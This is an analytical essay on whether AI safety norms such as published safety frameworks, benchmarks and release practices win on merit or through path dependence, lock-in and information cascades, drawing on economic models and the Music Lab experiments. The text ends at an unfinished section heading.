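# How path dependence and cumulative advantage shape which AI safety norms prevail

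## What would it mean for an AI safety norm to win by coming first?

An AI safety norm is a practice that AI developers expect of one another and are criticized for omitting, whether or not a law requires it. Within a few years, the companies that build the most capable models have settled on several such practices. A practice may have won because it does its job better than the alternatives, or because it appeared early, a few prominent companies adopted it, and the rest found it easier to follow than to start again. Both explanations can be true of the same norm, and most of the terms needed to distinguish them come from economics and sociology.

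### The norms in question

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and responding to those risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology when it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with published frameworks.

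Evaluations are the tests themselves. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. An evaluation suite is a collection of such tests. LAB-Bench, for example, is an open-source biology benchmark that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as part of a biological risk assessment.

A release norm is a customary way of making a model available. Meta published the weights of its Llama models (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run the model), while OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 and sold access through an interface. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats this split as path dependence that is already happening, since each way of releasing models brings its own form of governance and pattern of adoption.

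### Merit, order and advantage

The merit of a norm is how much it reduces harm relative to the burden it imposes, regardless of who has already adopted it. Adoption itself makes many norms more useful. A developer learns more from a benchmark on which every competitor has a score than from a slightly better one that nobody else has run. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that an option becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) separates direct effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, as when a growing number of hardware owners encourages more and better software. A popular benchmark plausibly has both, because its users get scores to compare and ready-made tools for running it. The definition of merit excludes these gains because otherwise every popular norm would have merit by definition.

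A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the qualities of the options. *Path Dependence* (Puffert, 2008) gives railway track as an example. George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same width for the first modern railways. Later lines matched it so that trains could run from one line to another, even though most engineers would have preferred a broader track. More than half of the world's routes now use that width.

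*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) gives a stricter definition, based on probability theory. A random process is called ergodic if, after long enough, the chance of finding it in a given state is the same wherever it began. A path-dependent process is not ergodic, typically because it has several states it could settle into and early events select among them. Puffert expects rules and institutions to behave much as technologies do, since in both cases people gain from a common practice that then becomes hard to change. This similarity justifies applying ideas about railway track to safety policies.

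Cumulative advantage, in which being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, drives many such processes. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the idea its best-known name in 1968, in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, after the line in Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have. He argued that eminent scientists received far more credit than obscure ones for comparable work. Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he quoted the case of two biologists, Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby, who published two joint papers back to back and took turns as senior author. The paper headed by Lewontin, who was better known to its readers, collected about 525 citations, and the other about 310. The comparison is imperfect, because one paper described a method and the other its results. Merton stressed that the claim holds only where the contributions are of equal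 or nearly equal quality, as when two people make the same discovery independently. The same condition applies to norms, so the rapid spread of a famous laboratory's policy is a sign of a Matthew effect only if an equally good policy from an obscure laboratory spread slowly.

Lock-in is a state in which adopters keep choosing an option because each would be worse off abandoning it alone. David describes people as content to carry on as they are, though they would be happier doing something else if everybody else did it too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies the same problem in its own proposal that laboratories open their safety claims to hostile replication. A laboratory that does so alone pays for the disclosure, documentation and outside checks, and gets nothing back from competitors who decline. Lock-in does not show whether an option is good or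 bad, and David says explicitly that a system can lock in to the best one available.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the sceptical economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that writers on path dependence had confused three claims with one another. They wanted to know which of these claims amounted to a market failure.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects, but the path it leads to is as good as any other. An example is a person who parts his hair on the left on a whim and does so for life. In the second degree, the choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time, so people regret the outcome without having made a mistake. In the third degree, the outcome is inferior and is, or once was, "remediable", meaning that somebody knew or could have learned that another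 option was better and there was a feasible way to get it, but people still ended up without it. This includes cases where the early choice was reasonable but the benefits of switching today would outweigh all the drawbacks.

In a hypothetical case, ten developers need to check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. One publishes a written exam for models, and the other nine copy it. The alternative is a practical trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with a model's help.

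Path dependence is first-degree if the exam and the trial catch the same dangerous models at the same cost. The exam won because it came out first, but nobody is worse off. Path dependence is second-degree if later models become good at coaching people through laboratory work, which a written exam cannot detect, but nobody could have foreseen this when the exam spread and switching now would cost more than it is worth. In that case, the developers chose sensibly and had bad luck.

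In the third case, everyone now knows that the trial is better. Suppose changing over would cost each of the ten developers 3 units, organising a joint change would cost another 10 in total, and the benefit would be 8 per developer, most of it to the public. Together the ten would spend 40 to gain 80. But a developer that moves alone recovers only 2 of its 3, because most of the benefit goes to other people and nobody can compare its results with anyone else's. So all ten keep the exam. Only in this case can a critic point to a better option that was available and that nobody took. That conclusion depends on the cost of organising the change. If it were 60, the ten would spend 90 to gain 80, and keeping the exam would be right.

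The degrees matter because people often treat "path dependence" as a criticism in itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from the history of the internet that "early design choices create path dependency", and that technical decisions can persist despite emerging risks. Such persistence could be second-degree or third-degree, depending on what the designers could have known and how much money and effort a later repair would have taken.

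David rejects the whole scheme because it grades outcomes by their efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of processes. He also finds the third degree close to incoherent, because if everyone knows they would gain even after paying every cost of moving, rational people should already have moved. Where the cost of moving keeps people in place, he asks whether a different start would have avoided that cost. In the invented case with the cost of 60, the developers are right to keep the exam, but everyone would have been better off if the trial had come first.

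Puffert's strongest real example falls between the two camps. British railways kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent, for a social rate of return of about 24 percent. But collieries and others owned the old wagons, regulation obliged the railways to carry them or compensate the owners, and there would have been little saving until most of the old wagons were gone. They were replaced only after the state had nationalised both the railways and the collieries. Whether this was a third-degree case depends on what it would have cost to change the ownership rules sooner, which Scott did not address.

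Liebowitz and Margolis thought third-degree path dependence was rare, largely because the owner of a better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money later. That argument is weaker for safety norms, because nobody owns a testing policy in a way that would let them recover such a subsidy, and many of the people the policy protects have no part in choosing it. Their test is still the right one for deciding whether anybody has failed, but it doesn't answer David's question of whether the order of events determined the outcome.

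### What evidence would separate merit from early lock-in

Repeated histories would be the best evidence. If the same competition could start over many times, a norm that won on merit should win nearly every time, while a norm that won through early accidents should often lose. Durand and Vergne (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, urge researchers to rely less on historical case studies and more on simulations, experiments and counterfactual analysis. The AI industry has had only one history, so evidence of this kind has to come from experiments on other sorts of choice, or from markets separate enough to count as reruns. (Liebowitz and Margolis make something of the fact that the same videocassette format won in America, Europe and Japan.)

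A single history can still contain a better rival that lost, but it is hard to show that the rival was better. Technologies improve with use, so an option that few people adopted may look poor only because nobody developed it, and its admirers may credit it with improvements it would never have had. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of the electric car, which some writers think might have overtaken petrol if manufacturers had persisted with it from around 1900, a claim nobody can prove or refute. Convincing evidence that a better option lost must therefore come from a real trial of that option, with results that do not depend on its popularity.

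If companies took up a norm soon after a famous laboratory did, before anyone had results, prestige explains the adoption better than quality does. Copying alone is weaker evidence of prestige, because policies spread for several reasons. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) distinguishes learning from the success or failure of a policy elsewhere, competition for resources, and emulation, in which policymakers respond to what seems appropriate. A developer that copies a test because the test caught a dangerous model at another company is learning, and so is choosing the test on its merits.

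The remaining sign is high switching costs. Klemperer says these arise when a customer has made an investment specific to one supplier and would have to repeat it with another. For a safety norm, the investment might be trained staff, internal software, or years of comparable scores. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how such costs, together with network effects, can tie entire markets to early choices. Klemperer adds that early adopters' preferences then count for more than those of later ones. Yet high switching costs show only that a norm could survive a better rival. To show that lock-in is harmful, one must also show that a better rival exists. Rewriting a framework is evidently not hard, since METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023, but giving up frameworks for some other approach might be.

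### Why similar policies prove neither

The twelve frameworks in METR's survey look quite similar. All include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. The similarity alone is not enough to conclude that the companies copied one another or that they all found the best answer.

Political scientists know the difficulty as Galton's problem: countries influence one another, so a researcher cannot treat their policies as independent observations. The opposite error is to see influence where there was none. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, call this "spurious diffusion", and their model of a government's decision shows how it happens. Let *U* be the payoff from the existing policy and *m* its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *V*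 and *n* be the same quantities for a new policy. An attempt at reform costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*; if it fails, the old policy stays. The government tries to change when

*pnV* + (1 − *p*)*mU* − *C* > *mU*,

which simplifies to *nV* − *mU* > *C*/*p*. In words, the new policy's advantage must exceed the cost of reform, scaled up for the risk of failure. Diffusion occurs when other governments' choices alter these quantities. But an outside pressure can alter them for everyone at once. Put AI developers in place of governments, and a new generation of more dangerous models lowers *m*, the effectiveness of existing precautions, at every company in the same season. All of them may then adopt similar new policies without so much as a glance at each other. As Braun and Gilardi point out, this explanation assumes that the problem has something like a natural solution, since otherwise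 independent decision-makers would be unlikely to agree.

Watching AI developers more closely may not show whether one adopted a norm because another did. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both enjoy thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing, which would make jumping prudent. Holding Joey back would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example influenced him, and a bystander cannot run that test. The paper's proof concerns the second case, in which the taste for thrills is hidden. Because friends tend to be alike, Joey's jump is a clue to Ian's tastes as well as his own, so it predicts Ian's jump even if it had no effect on him. To isolate the influence, a researcher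 has to measure the shared trait or make strong assumptions about it. Among AI developers, the shared trait might be the worries of their founders and staff.

The collapsing bridge illustrates a separate difficulty, that people with ties to each other also share surroundings that affect them all. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares a model in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they also learn from each other's experiments. The two produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for policy diffusion could have come from governments acting alone, although the remaining differences suggest ways to test for real learning.

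Safety frameworks have obvious common causes that could explain their similarities. METR traces the concept to its own 2023 proposal. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more have since joined them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks its signatories to define tiers of risk, and a California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework. A company that fears the theft of a dangerous model could also decide to guard the weights without copying anyone. Agreement on arbitrary details would be better evidence of copying, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta do all use the words "high" and "critical" for their risk levels. But even that is ambiguous, because computer-security specialists were rating software flaws as low, medium, high or critical long before these frameworks existed.

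## How can an early lead decide the outcome?

An early lead can decide which of two options wins even when every adopter chooses sensibly and knows what each option is currently worth. The standard demonstration is the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Economists had usually reasoned that markets choose the best technology. The social scientist Scott Page writes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, an introduction to the published version of Arthur's paper, that Arthur made this conclusion conditional. Markets can fail to choose the best technology when each adoption makes an option more attractive to the next adopter, which economists call increasing returns.

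### Arthur's two technologies

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each picks A or B and keeps it for good. Half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who naturally prefer B. The type of each new arrival is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Let *a* and *b* be the numbers who have already chosen A and B. An R type gets *x* + *ra* from choosing A and *rb* from choosing B, where *x* is the strength of the natural preference and *r* is the value of each earlier adoption. An S type gets *sa* from A and *y* + *sb* from B. (Arthur's notation is fuller, but only the differences between payoffs affect anyone's choice.) An S type therefore gives up on B when *sa* > *y* + *sb*, which rearranges to

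*a* − *b* > *y*/*s*.

By the same reasoning, an R type switches to B when *b* − *a* > *x*/*r*. Each of these two barriers is a natural preference divided by the value of one more adoption, so weaker preferences or stronger returns bring the barriers closer. Once A's lead passes its barrier, both types choose A and every new adoption widens the gap, so a small subsidy for B doesn't change anyone's choice.

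Until that happens, A's lead goes up by one when an R arrives and down by one when an S arrives. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk between two points of no return. If adopters keep arriving forever, the walk is certain to reach one of those points.

Suppose each earlier adoption is worth 1 unit to everybody, R types prefer A by 8.5 units and S types prefer B by only 2.5. S types switch when A leads by 3, and R types switch when B leads by 9. Because each step is a fair bet, the lead must average zero when the walk ends. If *P* is the chance that A wins, then 3*P* − 9(1 − *P*) = 0, so *P* is 9/12, or 75 percent. B wins the other 25 percent of the time. Yet A is better for the group as a whole, since a market entirely on A gives the average adopter 3 units more than a market entirely on B. In one history out of four, enough S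 types happen to turn up early. (Both the step-by-step treatment and Arthur's working paper print the formula with A and B swapped, which would make A less likely to win the more its supporters liked it.)

A head start has a similar effect. If both types have equally strong preferences of 5.5 units, the barriers are at 6 in each direction and each technology has an even chance. If two adopters choose A before the queue forms, A needs a further net gain of 4 and B needs 8, so A's chance rises to 8/12, or 67 percent. If each adoption is worth 2 units instead of 1, the barriers move in to 3, and the same head start gives A an 83 percent chance.

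An early lead does not decide the outcome when a technology's payoff stays the same or falls as more people adopt it. Arthur's example of a falling payoff is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. When payoffs fall this way, adopters tend to choose whichever technology is behind, and the shares end up close to equal regardless of the order in which adopters arrive.

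### Shares that settle without a monopoly

Increasing returns do not always end with one option taking everything. One example is the Pólya urn, which *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) traces to work by Eggenberger and Pólya in 1923. The urn might start with one maroon ball and one brown. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Drawing maroon first raises the chance of maroon on the second draw from 1/2 to 2/3. After a thousand draws, one more ball barely changes the mix, and the maroon share stabilises.

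After four draws, each possible number of maroon draws, from zero to four, has a probability of one in five. The totals are equally likely after any number of draws, so the maroon share can settle anywhere and is as likely to end up near 90 percent as near 50.

This differs from Arthur's result in the strength of the feedback. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, studies a version in which an option's chance of gaining the next adopter is proportional to its current number of adopters raised to a power *p*. If two options have 6 and 4 adopters, the leader's chance of gaining the next one is 60 percent when *p* is 1, as in the Pólya urn. It is 69 percent when *p* is 2 (36 against 16) and 55 percent when *p* is ½. One option eventually wins every new adopter whenever *p* is above 1, while the shares even out when *p* is below 1. Gottfried and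 Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, map the transition between these regimes and find hierarchical states when the feedback is close to proportional.

Oliveira also shows that with *p* above 1, a clear leader may take a long time to emerge but then tends to stay in front. Once the numbers are large, an option with 52 percent of adopters will almost never fall back to 51. A lasting split between two norms therefore doesn't prove that popularity brings no advantage, because popularity may attract newcomers only in proportion to each norm's share.

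### Copying when nobody gains from company

People can also make the same choice as others when they gain nothing from matching them. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choosers and ignore their own evidence, because the earlier choices seem to reveal more. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that patients turn down good kidneys for transplant because other patients ahead of them in the queue did so.

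The model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In an AI safety version, developers decide in turn whether to adopt a new safety test, which is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each has done private research that has a 70 percent chance of being right. Each can see earlier developers' decisions but not their research findings.

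The first developer follows its own research. If the second developer's research agrees with the first one's choice, it does the same. If not, the two findings cancel out and it tosses a coin. If both adopt the test, the third developer knows that the first had favourable research and that the second probably did. That evidence outweighs its own research even if that was unfavourable, so it adopts either way. The fourth developer therefore learns nothing from the third's choice. It is in the same position as the third and adopts too, as does everyone after it. Two early rejections produce a run of rejections in the same way.

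Suppose the test is worthwhile. The first two developers both reject it if the research misleads both of them (0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent), or if it misleads only the first and the second's coin toss then goes against the test (0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 10.5 percent), for a total of 19.5 percent. The chance that both adopt it, calculated the same way, is 59.5 percent. In the remaining 21 percent of cases the two developers split, their choices cancel out, and the third decides as if it were first. The share of cascades that end up wrong is 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25 percent.

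Copying helps a little, because a developer that relied only on its own research would be wrong 30 percent of the time. But if eleven developers pooled their research and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8 percent of the time. The cascade leaves most of the industry's knowledge unused. It also starts quickly. With these numbers, 79 percent of sequences are in a cascade after two decisions and 96 percent after four.

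A well-informed leader can leave later adopters worse off. If the first developer's research is 71 percent accurate and everyone else's is 70, the second developer always does best to follow the first, and so does everyone after it. The whole industry is then wrong 29 percent of the time because it relies on one company's research. The 1992 paper shows that later adopters would be better off if the leader's research were slightly less accurate than theirs, since the second developer would then act on its own evidence. Each developer can therefore have good reason to adopt the safety norms of the most expert laboratory, even if this leaves the industry with very little evidence for its practice.

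Cascades are also fragile, which is their main practical difference from Arthur's lock-in. Imitators add no information, so a cascade rests on the choices of the first few adopters however long it has run. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public finding less accurate than one person's private evidence can be enough to break it. Lock-in through payoffs, by contrast, gets stronger with every adopter. If developers run a safety test only because others do, a single credible study of its failures might persuade them to reconsider. If they run it because they need comparable scores, they might all accept the study's findings and still keep using the test.

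### What could make a safety norm more valuable as it spreads

Arthur's model applies to safety norms only if something about them corresponds to *r* and *s*, the amounts by which each earlier adoption raises the payoff to later adopters. The most direct candidate is comparability of results, since a benchmark becomes more useful as more developers report results on it. Shared tools and trained staff, the legitimacy that comes with following common practice, and reuse by lawmakers could have the same effect. The case for all of these rests mainly on analogy with other institutions.

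*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994), by the economic historian Paul David, gives the fullest account of why institutions might behave this way. One of his examples is the US Federal Reserve, which still has twelve regional banks because bankers in the main financial centres influenced the legislation of 1913. He attributes such persistence to shared expectations, investment in a common language, and rules that depend on one another.

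When people mainly want to do what others are doing, they tend to repeat a past solution because everyone remembers it, even if they first reached it by luck. Each repetition gives them more reason to expect the same next time. This is one way a safety norm could gain legitimacy. A company that publishes the usual kind of framework meets the expectations of journalists, customers and officials, while one with an unfamiliar approach has to explain itself, even if its approach is better. Some of that legitimacy probably works like a cascade, with outsiders assuming that what most companies do must be sensible, and that part would be fragile.

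David takes the point about language from the economist Kenneth Arrow. It concerns the codes that organisations use to filter and pass on information. Learning such a code is an investment that nobody can recover. Codes and job roles also work more smoothly the more people use them, so they never come up for replacement as machines do when they wear out. For AI developers, the equivalents would be the software and trained staff that make switching norms costly, along with managers who know what a given risk level commits them to. When staff change jobs or companies share software, one developer's investment also makes the norm cheaper for the next to adopt.

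The third reason is that an organisation's rules have to fit together. David notes that an organisation that recruits people by family or birthplace will find it harder to promote them on merit. Each later rule has to fit the earlier ones, so replacing an early rule disrupts many others. A safety framework built on capability thresholds could develop in the same way, as a company adds tests, safeguards and approval procedures that all refer to the thresholds.

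Law extends this process beyond the company. A statute that requires published frameworks, as California's does, makes having one more attractive relative to the alternatives. David observes that people who expect a precedent to bind them later have reason to spend money shaping it early, or to subsidise others who adopt their preferred rule. A developer that expects regulation could have the same motive to publish its policy first and encourage others to copy it.

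David warns against treating institutions as just another technology. He thinks they are generally less flexible and may collapse abruptly, rather than adapt, when their surroundings change. A safety norm might therefore look secure until shortly before developers abandon it.

### How well the models fit AI developers

Arthur assumes an endless queue of small adopters, whereas METR's survey found twelve companies with published safety frameworks. The chance that either technology has locked in after twelve adopters is about 18 percent in the example with barriers at 6, and 98 percent with barriers at 2. Lock-in among so few companies is therefore likely only if returns are large compared with the companies' own preferences.

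A developer's size has the opposite effect. If one prominent developer's adoption influences the others as much as three ordinary adoptions, then with barriers at 6, that adoption alone raises the norm's chance of prevailing from 50 to 75 percent.

The returns to adoption must also keep growing for long enough to outweigh developers' differing preferences. Arthur acknowledges that two technologies can share a market if the returns stop growing. Suppose a benchmark becomes 1 unit more useful with each of its first four adopters and no more useful after that. A developer that prefers another test by 5.5 units will never switch, however many others adopt the benchmark. It seems quite plausible that the gains level off this way when developers use a benchmark to compare models, since a developer probably learns more from the first few competitors' scores than from the twelfth.

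AI developers also look ahead, which the adopters in Arthur's model do not. Puffert reproduces an example of Arthur's in which everyone has the same tastes. Option A is worth 10 to the first adopter and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while option B starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone else, although after forty adoptions B would have been worth 16 and A is worth only 14. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that people who could foresee these values and talk to one another would agree to start with B. The objection has some force in an industry with about a dozen main developers.

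Puffert replies that in the cases people care about, nobody knows the payoffs in advance. That is surely true of safety tests, whose value depends on how well they work on models that do not exist yet. According to Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, foresight can even make things worse, because adopters who expect one option to prevail have a reason to choose it now. If developers can predict which norm will work best, they may avoid a bad lock-in, but if they can only predict which norm other companies will choose, they may reach one sooner.

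Developers can also revise their choices, unlike Arthur's adopters, who choose only once. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, gives conditions under which a process is ergodic in David's sense, meaning that its starting point eventually stops mattering. The process must have a limited number of states, the odds of moving between them must never change, and it must be able to get from any state to any other eventually. If companies occasionally reconsider their safety norms from scratch, an early lead would give a norm extra years of use but not permanent dominance. However, the odds of moving between norms are unlikely to stay fixed while AI changes this fast, and a few extra years with a poor norm could do a lot of harm.

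Page shows that increasing returns can occur without path dependence, and that the reverse is also true. To show that increasing returns are not enough to produce path dependence, he describes an urn that starts with one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, while drawing brown adds a batch of brown balls that grows every round. Each colour becomes more likely after it is drawn, so both have increasing returns, but brown takes over in every possible history. Page thinks petrol cars beat steam and electric ones in this way and would do so again in a million reruns. (Arthur, by contrast, thought steam might have proved better if it had been developed equally.) Similarly, a safety norm could become more useful with every adopter and still owe its success to merit.

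Page uses an urn with four colours in two pairs to show that path dependence does not require increasing returns. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown work the same way. No colour makes itself more likely on the next draw, but the balance between the two pairs behaves exactly like a Pólya urn, so early draws have a permanent effect. Safety practices could form similar pairs. A test for dangerous abilities makes a rule about safeguards more useful, because the rule needs something to trigger it, and the rule gives companies a reason to run the test. An industry might settle on one such pair over another even if no single practice gained from its own popularity.

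Page argues that path dependence usually arises because one choice interferes with another. In one of his examples, five people can buy two kinds of typewriter, and each kind becomes more useful as more of the five own it. Whatever the order of sales, all five end up with both. Order matters only if buying one kind makes the other less worth having, or if people can buy only one. Arthur's model includes this last restriction, since each adopter makes a single choice.

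An early lead is more likely to shut out a rival norm when a company cannot follow both. For example, a company cannot both publish a model's weights and keep them secret. But it can run two biology benchmarks on the same model if it has the staff and computing time, so the popularity of one is no great obstacle to the other.

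## What happens when the same competition is run several times?

Researchers can't rerun the history of the AI industry, but they have run the same competition between songs many times over. Between October 2004 and March 2005, Salganik, Dodds and Watts at Columbia University ran a website where visitors could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Visitors weren't told that the competition was being repeated. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes the experiment, which was meant to explain why hit songs, books and films do so much better than average when experts routinely fail to pick them in advance. If hits were simply better, experts should be able to spot them beforehand. The researchers suspected that people copy one another and so turn small early differences into large ones.

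### Sixteen histories of one song chart

The website, called Music Lab, attracted 14,341 participants, most of them through a site popular with American teenagers. Each saw a menu of 48 songs. When participants clicked on a song, they heard it, rated it from one to five stars, and then decided whether to download it. To make sure nobody already knew the music, the researchers sampled bands at random from a hosting site and dropped any that had toured widely or drawn much traffic. A student-radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the remaining names.

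The site sent a fifth of the participants to an independent condition, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, but learned nothing about the other worlds. Every world began with the same songs and all download counts at zero. If the final charts differed by more than sampling variation would explain, the difference must have come from how later visitors responded to earlier visitors' choices.

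The researchers ran this design twice, with new participants the second time. In the first experiment, each person saw the songs in a grid, in random order. In the second, each world listed its songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

A song's quality, for the purposes of the study, was its share of all downloads in the independent condition. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, later switched to the word "appeal", because what people choose on their own is not necessarily what is good. For inequality the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists also apply to incomes. If there are *S* songs and *mᵢ* is the market share of song *i*, then

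*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*mᵢ* − *mⱼ*| / 2*S*,

where the sums cover every pairing of songs. The coefficient is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when one song has everything. Four songs with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of downloads give a Gini of 0.25. If the split is 70, 10, 10 and 10, the Gini is 0.45.

The researchers measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's market shares in two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all 48 songs. A song with 5 percent of downloads in one world and 2 percent in another has a gap of 3 points for that pair. Some gap would appear by chance even if nobody copied anyone. To estimate how much, the researchers randomly split the roughly 1,400 independent participants into two halves, compared the halves, and repeated this a thousand times.

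Salganik and Watts report these figures for the two experiments:

| | Songs in random order | Songs ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Gini, people choosing alone | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini, the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Chance of listening to the current number one | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a mid-ranked song | about 7% | about 5% |

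Seeing the counts made success more unequal in all sixteen worlds and less predictable in both experiments. Ranking the songs increased inequality so much that every ranked world was more unequal than every unranked one. Ranking also raised unpredictability by about half, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than the 2006 paper's wording suggests. A ranked list shows people which songs are popular, but it also puts those songs where people look first, which would bring them listeners even if nobody cared about the counts.

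Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, although Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. When results were averaged over eight worlds, the same songs tended to do well in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.93 between their average ranks. A song's appeal affected its chances of success, but its rank in any one world also depended on luck. Somebody who saw only one world could not have told how lucky its number one had been.

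A third experiment used the ranked list again, with 2,930 older and more international participants. Inequality was about the same as before, but different songs won. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight ranked worlds, but it came fifth and sixth in the third experiment's two worlds. Unpredictability seemed to fall. Salganik and Watts suspect that fewer good songs were overlooked because the new participants listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, up from 3.5.

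Salganik and Watts also tried to predict one chart from another. For a ranked world in the second experiment, knowing what similar people chose when choosing alone reduced the error by 16 percent, compared with guessing that every song would do equally well. Knowing a chart from the third experiment reduced it by only 2 percent, so success with one crowd was almost no guide to success with another. Salganik and Watts call these results purely suggestive.

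### When the popularity is false

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether songs falsely shown as popular would become popular, using 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they reversed the chart in two of the worlds. The most downloaded song swapped positions and displayed download counts with the least downloaded, the second with the forty-seventh, and so on.

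For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the prophecy was not self-fulfilling for the market as a whole. The deception also led people to download fewer songs overall and made popularity match appeal less closely. Presumably many visitors started at the top of the list, disliked what they heard and left.

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) drew a more optimistic lesson from the same data. He asked what it would take for an inferior option to keep its lead. If the option's share of all choices so far is *s*, the next person must pick it with a probability of at least *s*, or its share will tend to fall. In the Pólya urn, this probability always equals *s*, exactly the minimum needed.

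Van de Rijt argues that people usually fall below this threshold. In his example, only 15 percent of people would choose an option on their own, but 95 percent of the early choosers happened to pick it. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices, the next one has a 55 percent chance of picking it. The option's share therefore tends to fall, which makes later newcomers less likely to pick it, and the share drifts back towards 15 percent.

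The inverted worlds fit this account. Inverting the chart put a worse song ahead of a better one in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and in all 20 the better song then gained ground. Among the later participants, the best song had already overtaken the song that replaced it at the top in both worlds, though in one by only 75 downloads to 74. In the 2006 experiments, the correlation between a song's popularity rank and its quality rank rose from the first half of the downloads to the second in 15 of the 16 worlds. By the second half of the unranked experiment, the correlation had reached roughly the level van de Rijt would expect if nobody had copied anyone. The recovery was less complete in the ranked worlds when the experiment ended.

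To see whether the correction would eventually be complete, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people. They chose between two options on each of seven questions, which ranged from wallpaper designs to fictional election candidates. He picked pairs that were similar in appeal, and 31 to 41 percent of people choosing alone preferred the less popular option. Other participants saw false counts that gave that option about 93 percent of the earlier choices. The first hundred of them chose it about half the time, though the share varied by question. By the end, the option preferred by people choosing alone had won a majority on all seven questions.

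This can be reconciled with the original findings because Salganik and colleagues measured market shares, and van de Rijt accepts that copying makes shares unequal and hard to predict. He claims only that the better option eventually overtakes the worse one in rank, and only where popularity serves purely as information. Lock-in can still occur when options become more useful as they spread, when dissent is penalized, or when people have limited access to alternatives. He tested the effect of limited access by showing some participants only the options that two earlier participants had chosen. In that condition, the less-liked option locked in on two of the seven questions.

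### Planted success outside the laboratory

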